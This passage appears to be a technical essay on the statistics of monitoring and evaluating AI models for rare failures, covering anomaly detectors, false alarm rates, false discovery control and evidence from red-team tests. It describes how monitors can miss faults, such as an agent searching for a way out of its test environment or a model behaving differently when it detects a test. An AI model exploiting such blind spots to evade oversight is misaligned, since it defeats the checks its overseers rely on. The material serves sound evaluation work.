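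The best online detector had an average AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. The best offline detector, which looked for directions in which the test cases varied more than the trusted ones, scored 0.936 and 0.791. This is some evidence that information about the alternative helps, even without labels. However, an offline detector that used a likelihood ratio scored only 0.828 on Mistral, slightly below the best online one. Its alternative was a single normal distribution fitted to the normal and anomalous test cases together, which may describe neither group well.

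The averages conceal large differences between subjects. These figures are averages over all the detectors:

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Llama had learned to answer the population and sentiment questions differently for Bob, but the detectors mostly failed to pick up the difference. Even the best one scored 0.581 on the population questions. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. An evaluator couldn't have predicted from Mistral's score on the population questions that the same methods would fail on Llama.

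Using several detectors at once offered limited protection. Activation-based detectors tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some of them. Influence-based detectors were more independent, and sometimes did modestly better than chance on tasks where the activation-based ones did not, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the scores.

The tasks were simple, the faults were artificial, and neither model was trying to hide anything. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but warn that they could do no better than chance on realistic tasks.

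### The cost of a wrong alternative

A likelihood ratio with the wrong alternative can be worse than a general test, so it is not always the better choice. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines and added a third class for "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as examples. The classifier put bottles and cans in the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

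The image experiments contain clearer cases. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares several scores on a model trained on clothing:

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC of the likelihood | AUROC of a likelihood ratio | AUROC of a score corrected for complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| House numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
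| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

The likelihood ratio fixed the failure on digits but could barely detect house numbers, which the plain likelihood had detected almost perfectly. The third score adjusts for how hard an image is to compress. Random noise hardly compresses at all, so the adjustment probably offsets its very low likelihood. A more elaborate score in the same comparison reached at least 0.96 on all eight kinds of unfamiliar image. A well-chosen method can therefore cover a known range of cases, but researchers could check this only because they had examples of all eight kinds.

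A calculation shows how bad the loss can be. Suppose our evaluator measures how many steps an agent takes in each run, in standard deviations from the average for acceptable agents, and these values, x, follow a normal distribution. The one fault she knows about makes agents give up early, which shifts the average to −2. The likelihood ratio of this fault to the baseline is

exp(−2x − 2),

which is large for short runs and small for long ones. With a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the best test for this fault flags runs below −1.645. A general test would flag runs more than 1.96 from the average in either direction.

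Now a new model has a different fault. It takes many extra steps because it keeps looking for a way out of the test environment, and its average is +3.

| Test | Runs flagged if the agent gives up early | Runs flagged if the agent looks for a way out |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio for giving up early | 64% | about 2 in a million |
| General test in both directions | 52% | 85% |

The likelihood ratio detects somewhat more cases of the fault it was built for and practically none of the other. It can also be badly misleading about a single run. Only one acceptable run in 16,000 would be as far from the average, in either direction, as a very long run at +4. Yet the ratio favours the baseline by 22,000 to 1, because an agent that gives up early would be even less likely to produce such a run. An evaluator who looked only at the ratio would therefore take abnormally long runs as the strongest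 evidence that the agent was normal.

She can protect herself by widening the alternative. Suppose she gives equal weight to shifts of −2 and +2, although she knows of no fault that makes runs longer. The run at +4 then counts against the baseline by about 200 to 1. The loss is small, because a run at −4 still counts against the baseline by about 200 to 1, compared with 400 to 1 under the original alternative. In general, an alternative that keeps half its weight on the known fault reduces the evidence for that fault by at most a factor of two.

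This wider ratio increases with distance from the average in either direction, so it ranks runs in the same order as the general test. The general test is therefore also a likelihood-ratio test, for an evaluator who thinks faults are equally likely to shorten or lengthen a run. Neither version would help with a fault that leaves the number of steps unchanged, such as an agent doing something forbidden in the usual number of steps. To catch that, she would have to measure something else.

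## Rare failures in a large stream of outputs

Even a monitor that measures the right thing will raise mostly false alarms if nearly all the outputs it screens are harmless. Suppose the evaluator has approved her new model, which now produces ten million outputs a day for the public. She still wants to know whether its failure rate is too high, but she now also wants to find the individual failures so that somebody can read them and act.

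### The share of alarms that are real

Let π be the base rate of failures and α the monitor's false alarm rate. Out of N outputs, Nπ are failures, and the monitor flags a share of these equal to its power. The other N(1 − π) are harmless, and it flags a share α of them. Therefore

share of alarms that are real = (π × power) / (π × power + (1 − π) × α).

Suppose one output in a million is a failure, and the monitor has a power of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. Ten million outputs contain ten failures, and the monitor catches nine of them. It also flags about 1,000 harmless outputs, so only 9 of the 1,009 alarms, or 0.9 per cent, are real.

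Bayes' rule gives the same answer in odds. The prior odds of a failure are one to a million, and an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.0001, or 9,000, so the posterior odds are 9 to 1,000. Even odds require a likelihood ratio of about a million. More power would hardly help, since catching all ten failures would raise the share of real alarms only to 1 per cent. To reach even odds, she has to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.9 in a million.

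The same arithmetic applies to language models used as monitors. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, an essay for general readers, Adam Kucharski imagines a model that searches each day's news for an event that happens on one day in 1,000. He assumes that it errs 1 per cent of the time, a figure taken from a ranking of how often models invent things when summarising documents. Ten out of eleven of its alarms would then be false. That error rate is an optimistic assumption, not a measurement of a working monitor, and serious AI misconduct may be far rarer than his event. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts found four serious incidents, or about one in 120 million. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would also have flagged about 48,000 harmless transcripts.

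The monitor in our example is still useful because it reduces ten million outputs to about 1,000 and keeps nine of the ten failures. A dozen people could read all the flagged outputs in a day, at five minutes per output. But the evaluator shouldn't let the monitor suspend users automatically, because 99 out of 100 suspensions would be wrong.

She could also run a second monitor on the flagged outputs. One of Kucharski's readers recalls that doctors tested for HIV this way in the 1980s, using a sensitive test first and a different test to confirm positive results. If the second monitor has the same error rates as the first, about eight failures and 0.1 false alarms will remain. This works only if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which they probably don't if they are built on similar AI models. Several of the detectors tried on the "quirky" language models failed on the same tasks.

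### Calibrating a one-in-a-million threshold

A tester who uses p-values also needs a threshold of about one in a million, and she has to know that it gives that false alarm rate. A conformal p-value that small requires about a million clean outputs, but a million is too few to measure the rate well, because they would produce one false alarm on average and could easily produce none or three. To measure the rate with a relative standard error of 20 per cent, she needs about 25 false alarms, and therefore about 25 million clean outputs.

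At this base rate, 25 million ordinary outputs also contain about 25 failures, of which the monitor would flag 22 or 23. If she counted these as false alarms, she would estimate the false alarm rate at almost twice its true value, so she has to read every flagged output in her calibration set before she can use the set.

Comparing models has the same problem, because an evaluator who claims a likelihood ratio of a million must know how rarely harmless outputs get the observed score. She could fit a curve to the scores of harmless outputs and extend it beyond the data, but the strength of the evidence then depends on which curve she picks. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a score at least six standard deviations above the average is about one in a billion. Under a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which looks much the same near the centre, it is about 1 in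 38,000.

### Intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem in the 1990s, when they built programs to detect break-ins from computers' activity records. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Stefan Axelsson (2000) imagined a small office network that produces a million records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000 records.

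With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66 per cent of alarms would be real. If the detector caught only 70 per cent of intrusions, that share would fall to 58 per cent. If detection stayed perfect but the false alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000 instead, it would fall to about 2 per cent. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system, rather than the ability to recognise intrusions.

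He thought that even a 50 per cent share of false alarms was probably too high, because studies of operators in power stations and mills suggested that most would stop trusting the system at that level. No one had run such experiments in computer security. If he is right, our evaluator can't count on her dozen readers to stay alert while reading 1,000 transcripts a day, only nine of which matter.

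Axelsson then compared his target of 70 per cent detection at 1 false alarm in 100,000 with published test results for two kinds of detector, which correspond roughly to the two criteria. *Anomaly detection* flags whatever is unusual for a user or program. *Signature detection* looks for the traces of known attacks. The anomaly detectors all had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, even though he used the most favourable figures available. Some of the other systems came close to the target, including the best signature detector in a large American military test. But the signature detectors' detection rates fell sharply when the testers tried attacks that were new to them.

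So describing the attack reduced false alarms but made detectors miss new attacks. The evidence is thin because Axelsson had only one study of anomaly detectors, and the military test used simulated traffic data that he couldn't obtain.

Security staff also don't have to treat each alarm separately. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is costly, and ignoring them all. Several alarms about the same user are stronger evidence than one, unless one harmless habit triggered them all.

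### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The evaluator may prefer to choose the share of false alarms she will tolerate and let the data determine the threshold. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a method for this in 1995. It controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged cases that are false alarms. To keep this rate at or below a level q among m cases, she

1. computes a p-value for every case and sorts them from smallest to largest,
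2. compares the k-th smallest with the limit q × k/m,
3. finds the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, and flags the k cases with the smallest p-values.

Suppose she screens 10,000 outputs with q = 0.1, and no output after the fifth meets its limit.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000004 | 0.00001 | yes |
| 2 | 0.000023 | 0.00002 | no |
| 3 | 0.000027 | 0.00003 | yes |
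| 4 | 0.000060 | 0.00004 | no |
| 5 | 0.000120 | 0.00005 | no |

She flags the first three outputs, including the second, which missed its own limit, because about 9 per cent of the flagged outputs should be false alarms, which is within the 10 per cent she allows. A set of 10,000 harmless outputs should produce about 10,000 × 0.000027 = 0.27 p-values as small as the third, and 0.27 is 9 per cent of the three she has.

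The threshold rises when many outputs have tiny p-values, so she can flag more of them. If there are hardly any failures, she will usually flag nothing. The rarer the failures are, the smaller their p-values must be for her to flag them. To flag nine failures among ten million outputs with q = 0.1, she needs nine p-values below 0.00000009, or one in 11 million, and 11 million clean outputs to calibrate them.

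### A posterior probability from the stream itself

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee without a prior, but their procedure also has a Bayesian meaning. Bradley Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, supposes that a share p₀ of the cases are clean and the rest anomalous. Each case has a score z. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a case is clean, given that its score is at least z, is

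Fdr(z) = p₀ × F₀(z) / F(z),

where F₀(z) is the probability that a clean case scores at least z, and F(z) is the probability that any case does. This is the *tail-area false discovery rate*. F₀(z) is an ordinary p-value, and the observed share of cases that score at least z is an estimate of F(z). With p₀ set to 1, the formula becomes the calculation that gave 9 per cent above. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure therefore flags cases whose estimated posterior probability of being clean, averaged over everything beyond the threshold, is at most q.

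The average hides differences between the flagged cases, since one that barely passes the threshold is more likely to be clean than one far beyond it. The *local false discovery rate* replaces the tail probabilities with densities at the exact score:

fdr(z) = p₀ × f₀(z) / f(z).

A *Comment* (2008) on Efron's paper argues that when there are many tests, the fundamental quantity is the posterior probability that a case with a score of exactly z is clean, not the p-value.

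Efron's main example compares the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men. Seventeen genes scored between 3.1 and 3.3 standard deviations above the average, where he expected 2.68 if they were unrelated to the disease. The local false discovery rate there is about 2.68/17, or 0.16, though a smoothed estimate gives 0.24. Because the 17 is a count, he didn't have to describe how a cancer-related gene would score. He also estimated the prior from the scores rather than choosing it by judgement, and found that about 93 per cent of the genes were probably unrelated to the disease.

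With a limit of 0.2 on the local rate, Efron could report 51 genes. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at q = 0.1 reported 60. Both are small fractions of the about 422 genes that the model implies are involved. Most of those 422 had unremarkable scores, and Efron would expect a repeat of the study to produce a different list of about 50 genes that barely overlapped with the first.

A local false discovery rate of 0.2 means the odds are 4 to 1 that a case is anomalous. If at most a tenth of cases are anomalous, reaching those odds requires a Bayes factor of at least 36. For failures that occur at a rate of one in a million, the required Bayes factor is about four million.

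Efron's method also works less well when there are few failures. Suppose our evaluator finds four outputs in a range of scores where she expected one harmless output. The estimated local rate is 0.25, but the count could easily have been two or six, which would have given 0.5 or 0.17. She may have to use a prior from other models or read the four outputs.

An evaluator may know more about an output than its score, and Efron shows how to adjust for this. If a gene has a local false discovery rate of 0.40 based on a one-in-ten prior chance of being involved, the rate falls to 0.069 when researchers had already given that gene an even chance. The evaluator should make the same adjustment for an output from an agent that has already misbehaved.

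### When the baseline is slightly too narrow

All these estimates depend on F₀ or f₀, the description of clean cases. In two other genetic studies, Efron found that most scores, which should have come from unaffected genes, didn't follow the standard normal distribution that theory predicted. He fitted a new normal curve, which he called the *empirical null*, to the middle of the data and ran the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure again with q = 0.1.

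| Study | Genes flagged with the theoretical baseline | Genes flagged with the empirical null |
|---|---|---|
| Two inherited types of breast cancer | 107 | 0 |
| HIV infection | 22 | 180 |

Researchers had used the breast cancer data to compare methods, assuming that a better method would find more genes, but by Efron's estimate there may have been no genes to find.

Scores can spread more widely than expected because of unrecorded differences, such as the patients' ages, or because the cases are correlated. If the true standard deviation is 1.1 instead of the assumed 1, more than twice as many clean cases as expected will score more than 3 from the mean. The effect grows further into the tail, so a threshold meant to give one false alarm per million clean cases would give about eight.

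An AI evaluator should therefore expect a monitor calibrated in the laboratory to produce more false alarms when people use the model in new ways. She can follow Efron's approach and re-estimate the baseline from the deployed model's outputs, but in his simulations re-estimation made the estimated false discovery rates two to three times less precise near the threshold. The approach also assumes that most ordinary-looking outputs are harmless, so a frequent failure that looks normal would become part of the baseline.

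### Failures that show only in aggregate

Sometimes the evaluator can establish that a stream contains failures without identifying any of them. The statistician John Tukey told his students about a young psychologist who was proud that 11 of his 250 tests were significant at the 5 per cent level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey called this check on a whole set of tests *higher criticism*.

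Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, turned it into a test that doesn't depend on a single significance level. For each level t up to some maximum, they compare the share of the n p-values that are at or below t with the share expected by chance, and take the largest standardised excess:

HC = max over t of √n × (share of p-values ≤ t − t) / √(t(1 − t)).

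In one simulation, 1,000 of a million cases have scores shifted up by 2.04 standard deviations. The shift is too small to make individual cases stand out, since the highest of a million clean scores is usually near 5. But it noticeably raises the number of cases that score above 4.08. Clean cases should contribute about 23 and shifted ones about 21 more, and the total of 44 is more than four standard deviations above the 23 expected from clean cases alone. The excess is good evidence that something is wrong, but only nearly half of the 44 cases are anomalous, and their scores don't separate them well from the clean ones. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with q = 0.1 would usually flag no more than a handful of cases.

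The threshold of 4.08 is twice the size of the shift. Anomalies are most common near 2.04, but clean cases are common there too. Further out, clean cases become rare faster than anomalies do, so the evidence for an anomaly is stronger.

Donoho and Jin worked out how weak such anomalies can be before no test can find them. Let the share of anomalies be n^(−β) and their shift be √(2r ln n). For β between 1/2 and 3/4, a likelihood ratio test that knows both numbers succeeds in large samples if

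r > β − 1/2.

Higher criticism reaches the same limit without knowing either number. A test based on the highest score, or on the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, needs

r > (1 − √(1 − β))²,

which is a higher bar. With β = 0.6, ten million outputs would contain about 630 anomalies. The limit is a shift of 1.8 standard deviations for higher criticism and 2.1 for the highest score. Fisher's method for combining p-values fails throughout this range. These are results for very large samples, and Donoho and Jin warn that close to the limit the necessary samples can be enormous.

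When β is above 3/4, which means fewer than about 56 anomalies in a stream of ten million, the two limits are the same and higher criticism has no advantage. It therefore doesn't help with our ten failures, which the evaluator can find only if they stand out individually. Higher criticism suits a fault that slightly changes hundreds or thousands of outputs, such as one that makes an agent a little more evasive in certain conversations.

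An excess this small could also come from a poor baseline. If the clean scores had a standard deviation of 1.1, about 104 of a million would exceed 4.08 without any anomalies. In *Sparse Anomaly Detection Across Referentials*, Stoepker, Castro and Arias-Castro (2023) avoid this problem by not specifying a baseline. They take several measurements of each subject, rank the subjects on each measurement, and test whether a few subjects rank high too consistently. An evaluator could rank 10,000 agents by their number of steps, failed logins and outside connections without knowing the usual distribution of any of these. However, the test requires a clean agent's measurements to be independent of one another, and a long task would probably increase all three.

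### Drug-safety surveillance

Drug regulators have run frequentist and Bayesian scores side by side for years. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects to large databases, and analysts look for pairs of a drug and a reaction that appear together more often than expected. Nobody knows how many people took the drug without harm, so they compare reports with reports:

| | Reports of the reaction | Other reports |
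|---|---|---|
| The drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

One frequentist score is the *reporting odds ratio*, (a/c)/(b/d). According to *Pharmacovigilance analysis of central nervous system adverse events associated with sevoflurane*, a pair usually counts as a signal if the lower end of the ratio's 95 per cent confidence interval is above 1 and there are at least three reports.

The minimum matters because many reactions are so rare that a single report looks dramatic. Suppose we expect 0.01 reports of a pair, based on the database, and one arrives. The ratio is about 100, and if the other counts are large, the lower end of its interval is about 14. But if an analyst screens 100,000 such pairs, about 1,000 will have a report by chance.

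Bayesian scores deal with this by *shrinkage*, which pulls the estimated ratio of observed to expected reports towards 1, more strongly when there are few reports. In a simple version, the prior adds half a report to both the observed and expected counts. One report against 0.01 expected then gives 1.5/0.51, or about 2.9, instead of 100. With 300 reports against 3 expected, the raw ratio is also 100, but the estimate only falls to about 86.

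Drug-safety studies commonly describe a trade-off between frequentist and Bayesian scores. *Suspected adverse drug reactions of rivaroxaban reported in the United States* calls the frequentist scores sensitive but prone to false positives when reports are few, and the Bayesian ones more specific but slower. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* applied two scores of each kind to patients' posts, and the frequentist ones produced more signals.

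For rare reactions, the number of signals can vary greatly with the formula used. *Verification of the “Upward Variation in the Reporting Odds Ratio Scores” to Detect the Signals of Drug–Drug Interactions* looked for pairs of drugs that together might cause Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and dangerous skin reaction. Among 3,924 combinations, a score with shrinkage flagged 712. Two formulas without shrinkage flagged 2,112 and 1,758, but a third flagged only 637, so shrinkage isn't the only way to limit the number of signals. These counts don't show which signals were false, since nobody knows which combinations cause the reaction.

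Much of the difference in speed may come from the thresholds. Suppose 0.1 reports are expected. With the simple prior above, the fifth percentile of the posterior distribution for the ratio is 0.95 after two reports, 1.8 after three and 2.8 after four. Some analysts declare a signal when this percentile passes 1, which would happen at the third report, when the frequentist rule would also allow a signal. Others wait until it passes 2, which would take a fourth report.

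PROTECT, a large European research project, reached a similar conclusion from its own comparisons. According to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, the project found that analysts can choose a score mainly for how easy it is to use and interpret, but should set the threshold by weighing early detection against the number of signals and the staff available to check them. However, the score did matter in the simulations in *An evaluation of statistical approaches to postmarketing surveillance*, where a likelihood ratio test did better than the usual methods in almost every experiment.

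Many analysts now use several scores together. *Neurological adverse events of ROS1 inhibitors for non-small cell lung cancer* calculates two frequentist and two Bayesian scores and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to correct for multiple tests. *Pharmacovigilance study of GLP-1 receptor agonists for metabolic and nutritional adverse events* counts a drug-event pair as a signal only if all four scores pass their thresholds. This rule removes more chance findings than any one score would, but a new danger isn't flagged until the last of the four scores passes its threshold.

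## What few or no observed failures establish

An evaluator testing a model before release usually has far fewer outputs than a monitor in daily use, and often sees no failures. Suppose the 2,000 tasks in the running example had produced no flags instead of six. An acceptable model would produce no flags 13.5 per cent of the time, and a model with half its failure rate would do so 37 per cent of the time. Seeing no flags is a good result, but it is consistent with many different failure rates.

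### The rule of three

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of a clean result in n independent tasks is (1 − p)^n. An evaluator who wants an upper limit on p with 95 per cent confidence looks for the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the *rule of three*. After 2,000 clean tasks, the upper limit is 3/2,000, or 1.5 in 1,000. To get the limit down to one in a million, she would need three million clean tasks.

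The same reasoning gives a limit when there are a few failures. She looks for the rate at which the probability of seeing so few would be 5 per cent:

| Failures observed | Upper limit, n tasks | Upper limit, 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 2.4 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 3.1 in 1,000 |
| 6 | 11.8/n | 5.9 in 1,000 |

As with any frequentist limit, the 95 per cent describes how often the method gives a correct limit. If the model's true rate were above 1.5 in 1,000, fewer than one such test in 20 would find no failures. A Bayesian who starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible gets almost exactly the same limit, and can say there is a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is below it. But hardly anyone would start from that prior.

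Suppose the evaluator tolerates at most 2 flags in 1,000 tasks and presumes that the model exceeds this rate until the data show otherwise. If she runs 2,000 tasks, a model that is flagged at exactly this rate has a 0.018 probability of producing no flags, so a clean result is enough to pass a model at the 5 per cent level. A single flag would fail it, because the probability of one flag or none is 0.09. But an acceptable model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 13.5 per cent chance of a clean result, so the test would fail about six such models out of seven. With 10,000 tasks she could allow up to 12 flags, and 79 per cent of these acceptable models would pass. A longer test that allows some flags is therefore much better than a short one that allows none.

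### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

An upper limit on the failure rate doesn't measure how much an evaluator's confidence in the model's safety should increase. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses likelihood ratios to measure this. The paper is a single-author preprint from the research laboratory of APIsec, a security firm. Kaur claims no new mathematics, so the formulas are easy to check.

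Kaur compares two rates, a higher one p and a lower one rp. In the main examples r is one half, because a 50 per cent reduction in harm is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. A clean result in n independent prompts multiplies the odds on the higher rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n ≈ e^(−np(1 − r)).

If the evaluator wants a clean result to multiply those odds by some factor τ, such as one half, she sets this expression equal to τ and solves for n:

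n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r)).

The number of clean prompts is therefore inversely proportional to the failure rate. With r at one half, it comes to:

| Higher failure rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

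Which column she needs depends on her prior odds and on how bad each mistake would be. The numbers also depend on r. She needs 138 clean prompts to halve the odds that the model fails on 1 prompt in 100 rather than 1 in 200. She would need 69 if the alternative were a model that never fails, and about 690 if it were a model with a failure rate only 10 per cent lower.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the odds that its failure rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200 fall by a factor of nearly 14. But the odds that the rate is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 20,000 fall by a factor of only 1.03. Kaur calculates that with at most 100,000 prompts, even if the model refuses them all, a developer can't halve the odds of any rate below about 1 in 72,000 relative to a rate half as large. For rarer harms, the developer would need another kind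 of evidence.

The frequentist upper limit from the same 520 clean prompts is 0.57 per cent, or about 1 in 174, whichever rates the evaluator wants to compare. Like the likelihood ratios, it shows that the result is evidence against high rates but can't distinguish between low ones. However, she can always report an upper limit, even when it has no bearing on her decision. If she would tolerate a particular harm only once in 10,000 requests, "below 1 in 174 with 95 per cent confidence" is true but doesn't help her decide. The likelihood ratio of 1.03 makes this obvious, though the true rate may be neither of the two it compares.

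### One failure

A single failure in n prompts contributes a factor of 1/r, because it is that much more probable at the higher rate. The other n − 1 clean prompts count for the lower rate as before, so the odds on the higher rate change by

(1/r) × [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^(n − 1).

If failures are very rare, the clean prompts hardly matter and one failure doubles the odds when r is one half. If failures should have been common, one failure is surprisingly few. For 520 prompts, the figures are:

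| Higher failure rate | Clean result | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

The two results carry equal evidence when np(1 − r) is half of ln(1/r), which gives

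p = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)).

For 520 prompts, this rate is about 1 in 750. At that rate, a clean result (no failures) favours the lower rate by 1.4 to 1, and one failure favours the higher rate by the same amount. Kaur concludes that a clean result is stronger evidence than a failure above this rate and weaker evidence below it.

This is correct, but it does not mean that a clean result would outweigh a failure found elsewhere. At twice the crossing rate, one failure favours neither hypothesis, and above that it favours the safer one. In the comparison of 1 in 100 with 1 in 200, the expected number of failures is 5.2 at the higher rate and 2.6 at the lower, so a model with one failure has done better than expected under either. One failure therefore favours the lower rate, and a clean result favours it more strongly.

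A failure also shows that a model is capable of the behavior, which no clean result can rule out. If an evaluator can reproduce a model's instructions for making a weapon, she knows that the model can give them, but 520 refusals don't show that it can't. Kaur warns against directly comparing the strength of these two findings, because one concerns what the model can do and the other concerns how often it does it.

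### Better tests and clustered prompts

A clean result can also be made more informative by using a test that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. Kaur replaces p with the probability that a test would produce a failure from an unsafe model, and rp with the probability that it would produce one from an acceptable model. Suppose a team of experts would break 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team cannot break a model, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team would break 85 per cent of acceptable models instead of 10 per cent, the odds fall only by a factor of 1.5. Kaur made these percentages up, and real evaluators would have to measure them, for example by trying the team on a model known to be unsafe. Even those measurements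 could mislead if the new model behaves differently when it detects a test.

An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. Prompts in a benchmark can depend on one another too, because their authors often write many variants of one template. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

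1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153.

Kaur calls this an approximation and recommends a *beta-binomial* model, in which each family has its own failure rate. With the same family size and correlation, the upper limit from 520 clean prompts doubles from 0.57 to about 1.2 per cent. When 1 in 100 is compared with 1 in 200, the likelihood ratio falls from 13.7 to about 3.6 for a clean result and from 6.8 to about 1.8 for a single failure. At 1 in 1,000, a clean result is also weaker evidence, but a single failure counts slightly more heavily against the model because the clean prompts around it provide less evidence.

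Several answers to the same prompt are also a cluster. Kaur describes a disclosure in which Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and counted prompts rather than responses. Readers can't use those figures to calculate the share of harmful responses, which is what matters to users.

### The least favourable prior

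When a test produces few or no failures, the data can't correct a bad prior. Engineers who assess self-driving cars have studied this problem because fatal accidents are so rare that a test fleet may never have one. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses a method called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the beliefs she can justify, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the car meets its design goal". Many different priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that leaves her with the least confidence in the car after the test, so her remaining confidence doesn't depend on details she made up.

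In one example, human drivers in the United States have 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The manufacturer aims for a car 100 times safer, and before the test the assessor is 90 per cent confident that it has succeeded. She wants to be 95 per cent confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If no one dies during the test, the least favourable prior has only two possible rates. It puts the 90 per cent exactly at the design goal, since a safer car would have been more likely to pass the test. It puts the other 10 per cent just above the human rate, because an unsafe car with that rate is the hardest to detect.

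Her odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by 2.1. After n miles without a death, the likelihood ratio is about e^(n × 0.0000000108), which reaches 2.1 at 69 million miles. A study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the rule of three and got 3 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles.

Although the method is conservative, it gives the lower figure because the assessor was already 90 per cent confident before any driving. With 95 per cent confidence she wouldn't have needed to drive at all, with about 50 per cent she would have needed as many miles as RAND calculated, and with 10 per cent she would have needed 476 million. The method uses cautious assumptions for whatever she left unspecified, but takes her 90 per cent as given. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simple backup systems that engineers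 can verify separately, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. They also say that nobody yet knows how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars.

### When someone dies in the test

The result is very different once there are failures. Zhao and colleagues ask how many miles the fleet would need to drive, with 43 fatal accidents, to support 95 per cent confidence in a rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers. They chose 43 because that is the expected number at that rate over the 5 billion miles in RAND's calculation. Standard Bayesian priors require about 6.4 billion miles. The conservative method requires 79 billion, 10 to 20 times as many as the other methods.

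The extra miles come almost entirely from an assumption about the best possible car. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car could have a fatal accident rate below one per quadrillion (10^15) miles, since a tyre or an engine can always fail. When no one has died, the least favourable prior puts the 90 per cent probability at the design goal. After 43 deaths, it moves that probability to the lowest rate allowed, where 43 deaths would be practically impossible, so the assessor needs an enormous number of further miles without a death to overcome it. If the lowest possible rate were one per trillion (10^12) miles instead, the same formula would require about 45 billion miles rather than 79 billion, and hardly anyone could say which limit is right.

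A single death is enough to reverse the comparison with the frequentist limit. To claim that the car is as safe as a human driver, the miles required are:

| Fatal accidents | Frequentist upper limit | Conservative method, 90 per cent prior confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 69 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 1.6 billion |

The same thing can happen to our evaluator. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that the new model's rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and wants to know whether it is within her tolerance of 2 in 1,000. After a clean result in 2,000 tasks, she can be 98.5 per cent confident that it is, using the conservative method. If there is one flag and she believes that no model could have a rate below 1 in 100,000, her confidence falls to 71 per cent. If she thinks the lowest possible rate is one in a million, it falls to 20 per cent. Her confidence falls even though a model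 with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would be expected to produce two flags, because she has not ruled out the possibility that acceptable models almost never fail.

### A new version, and a known type of failure

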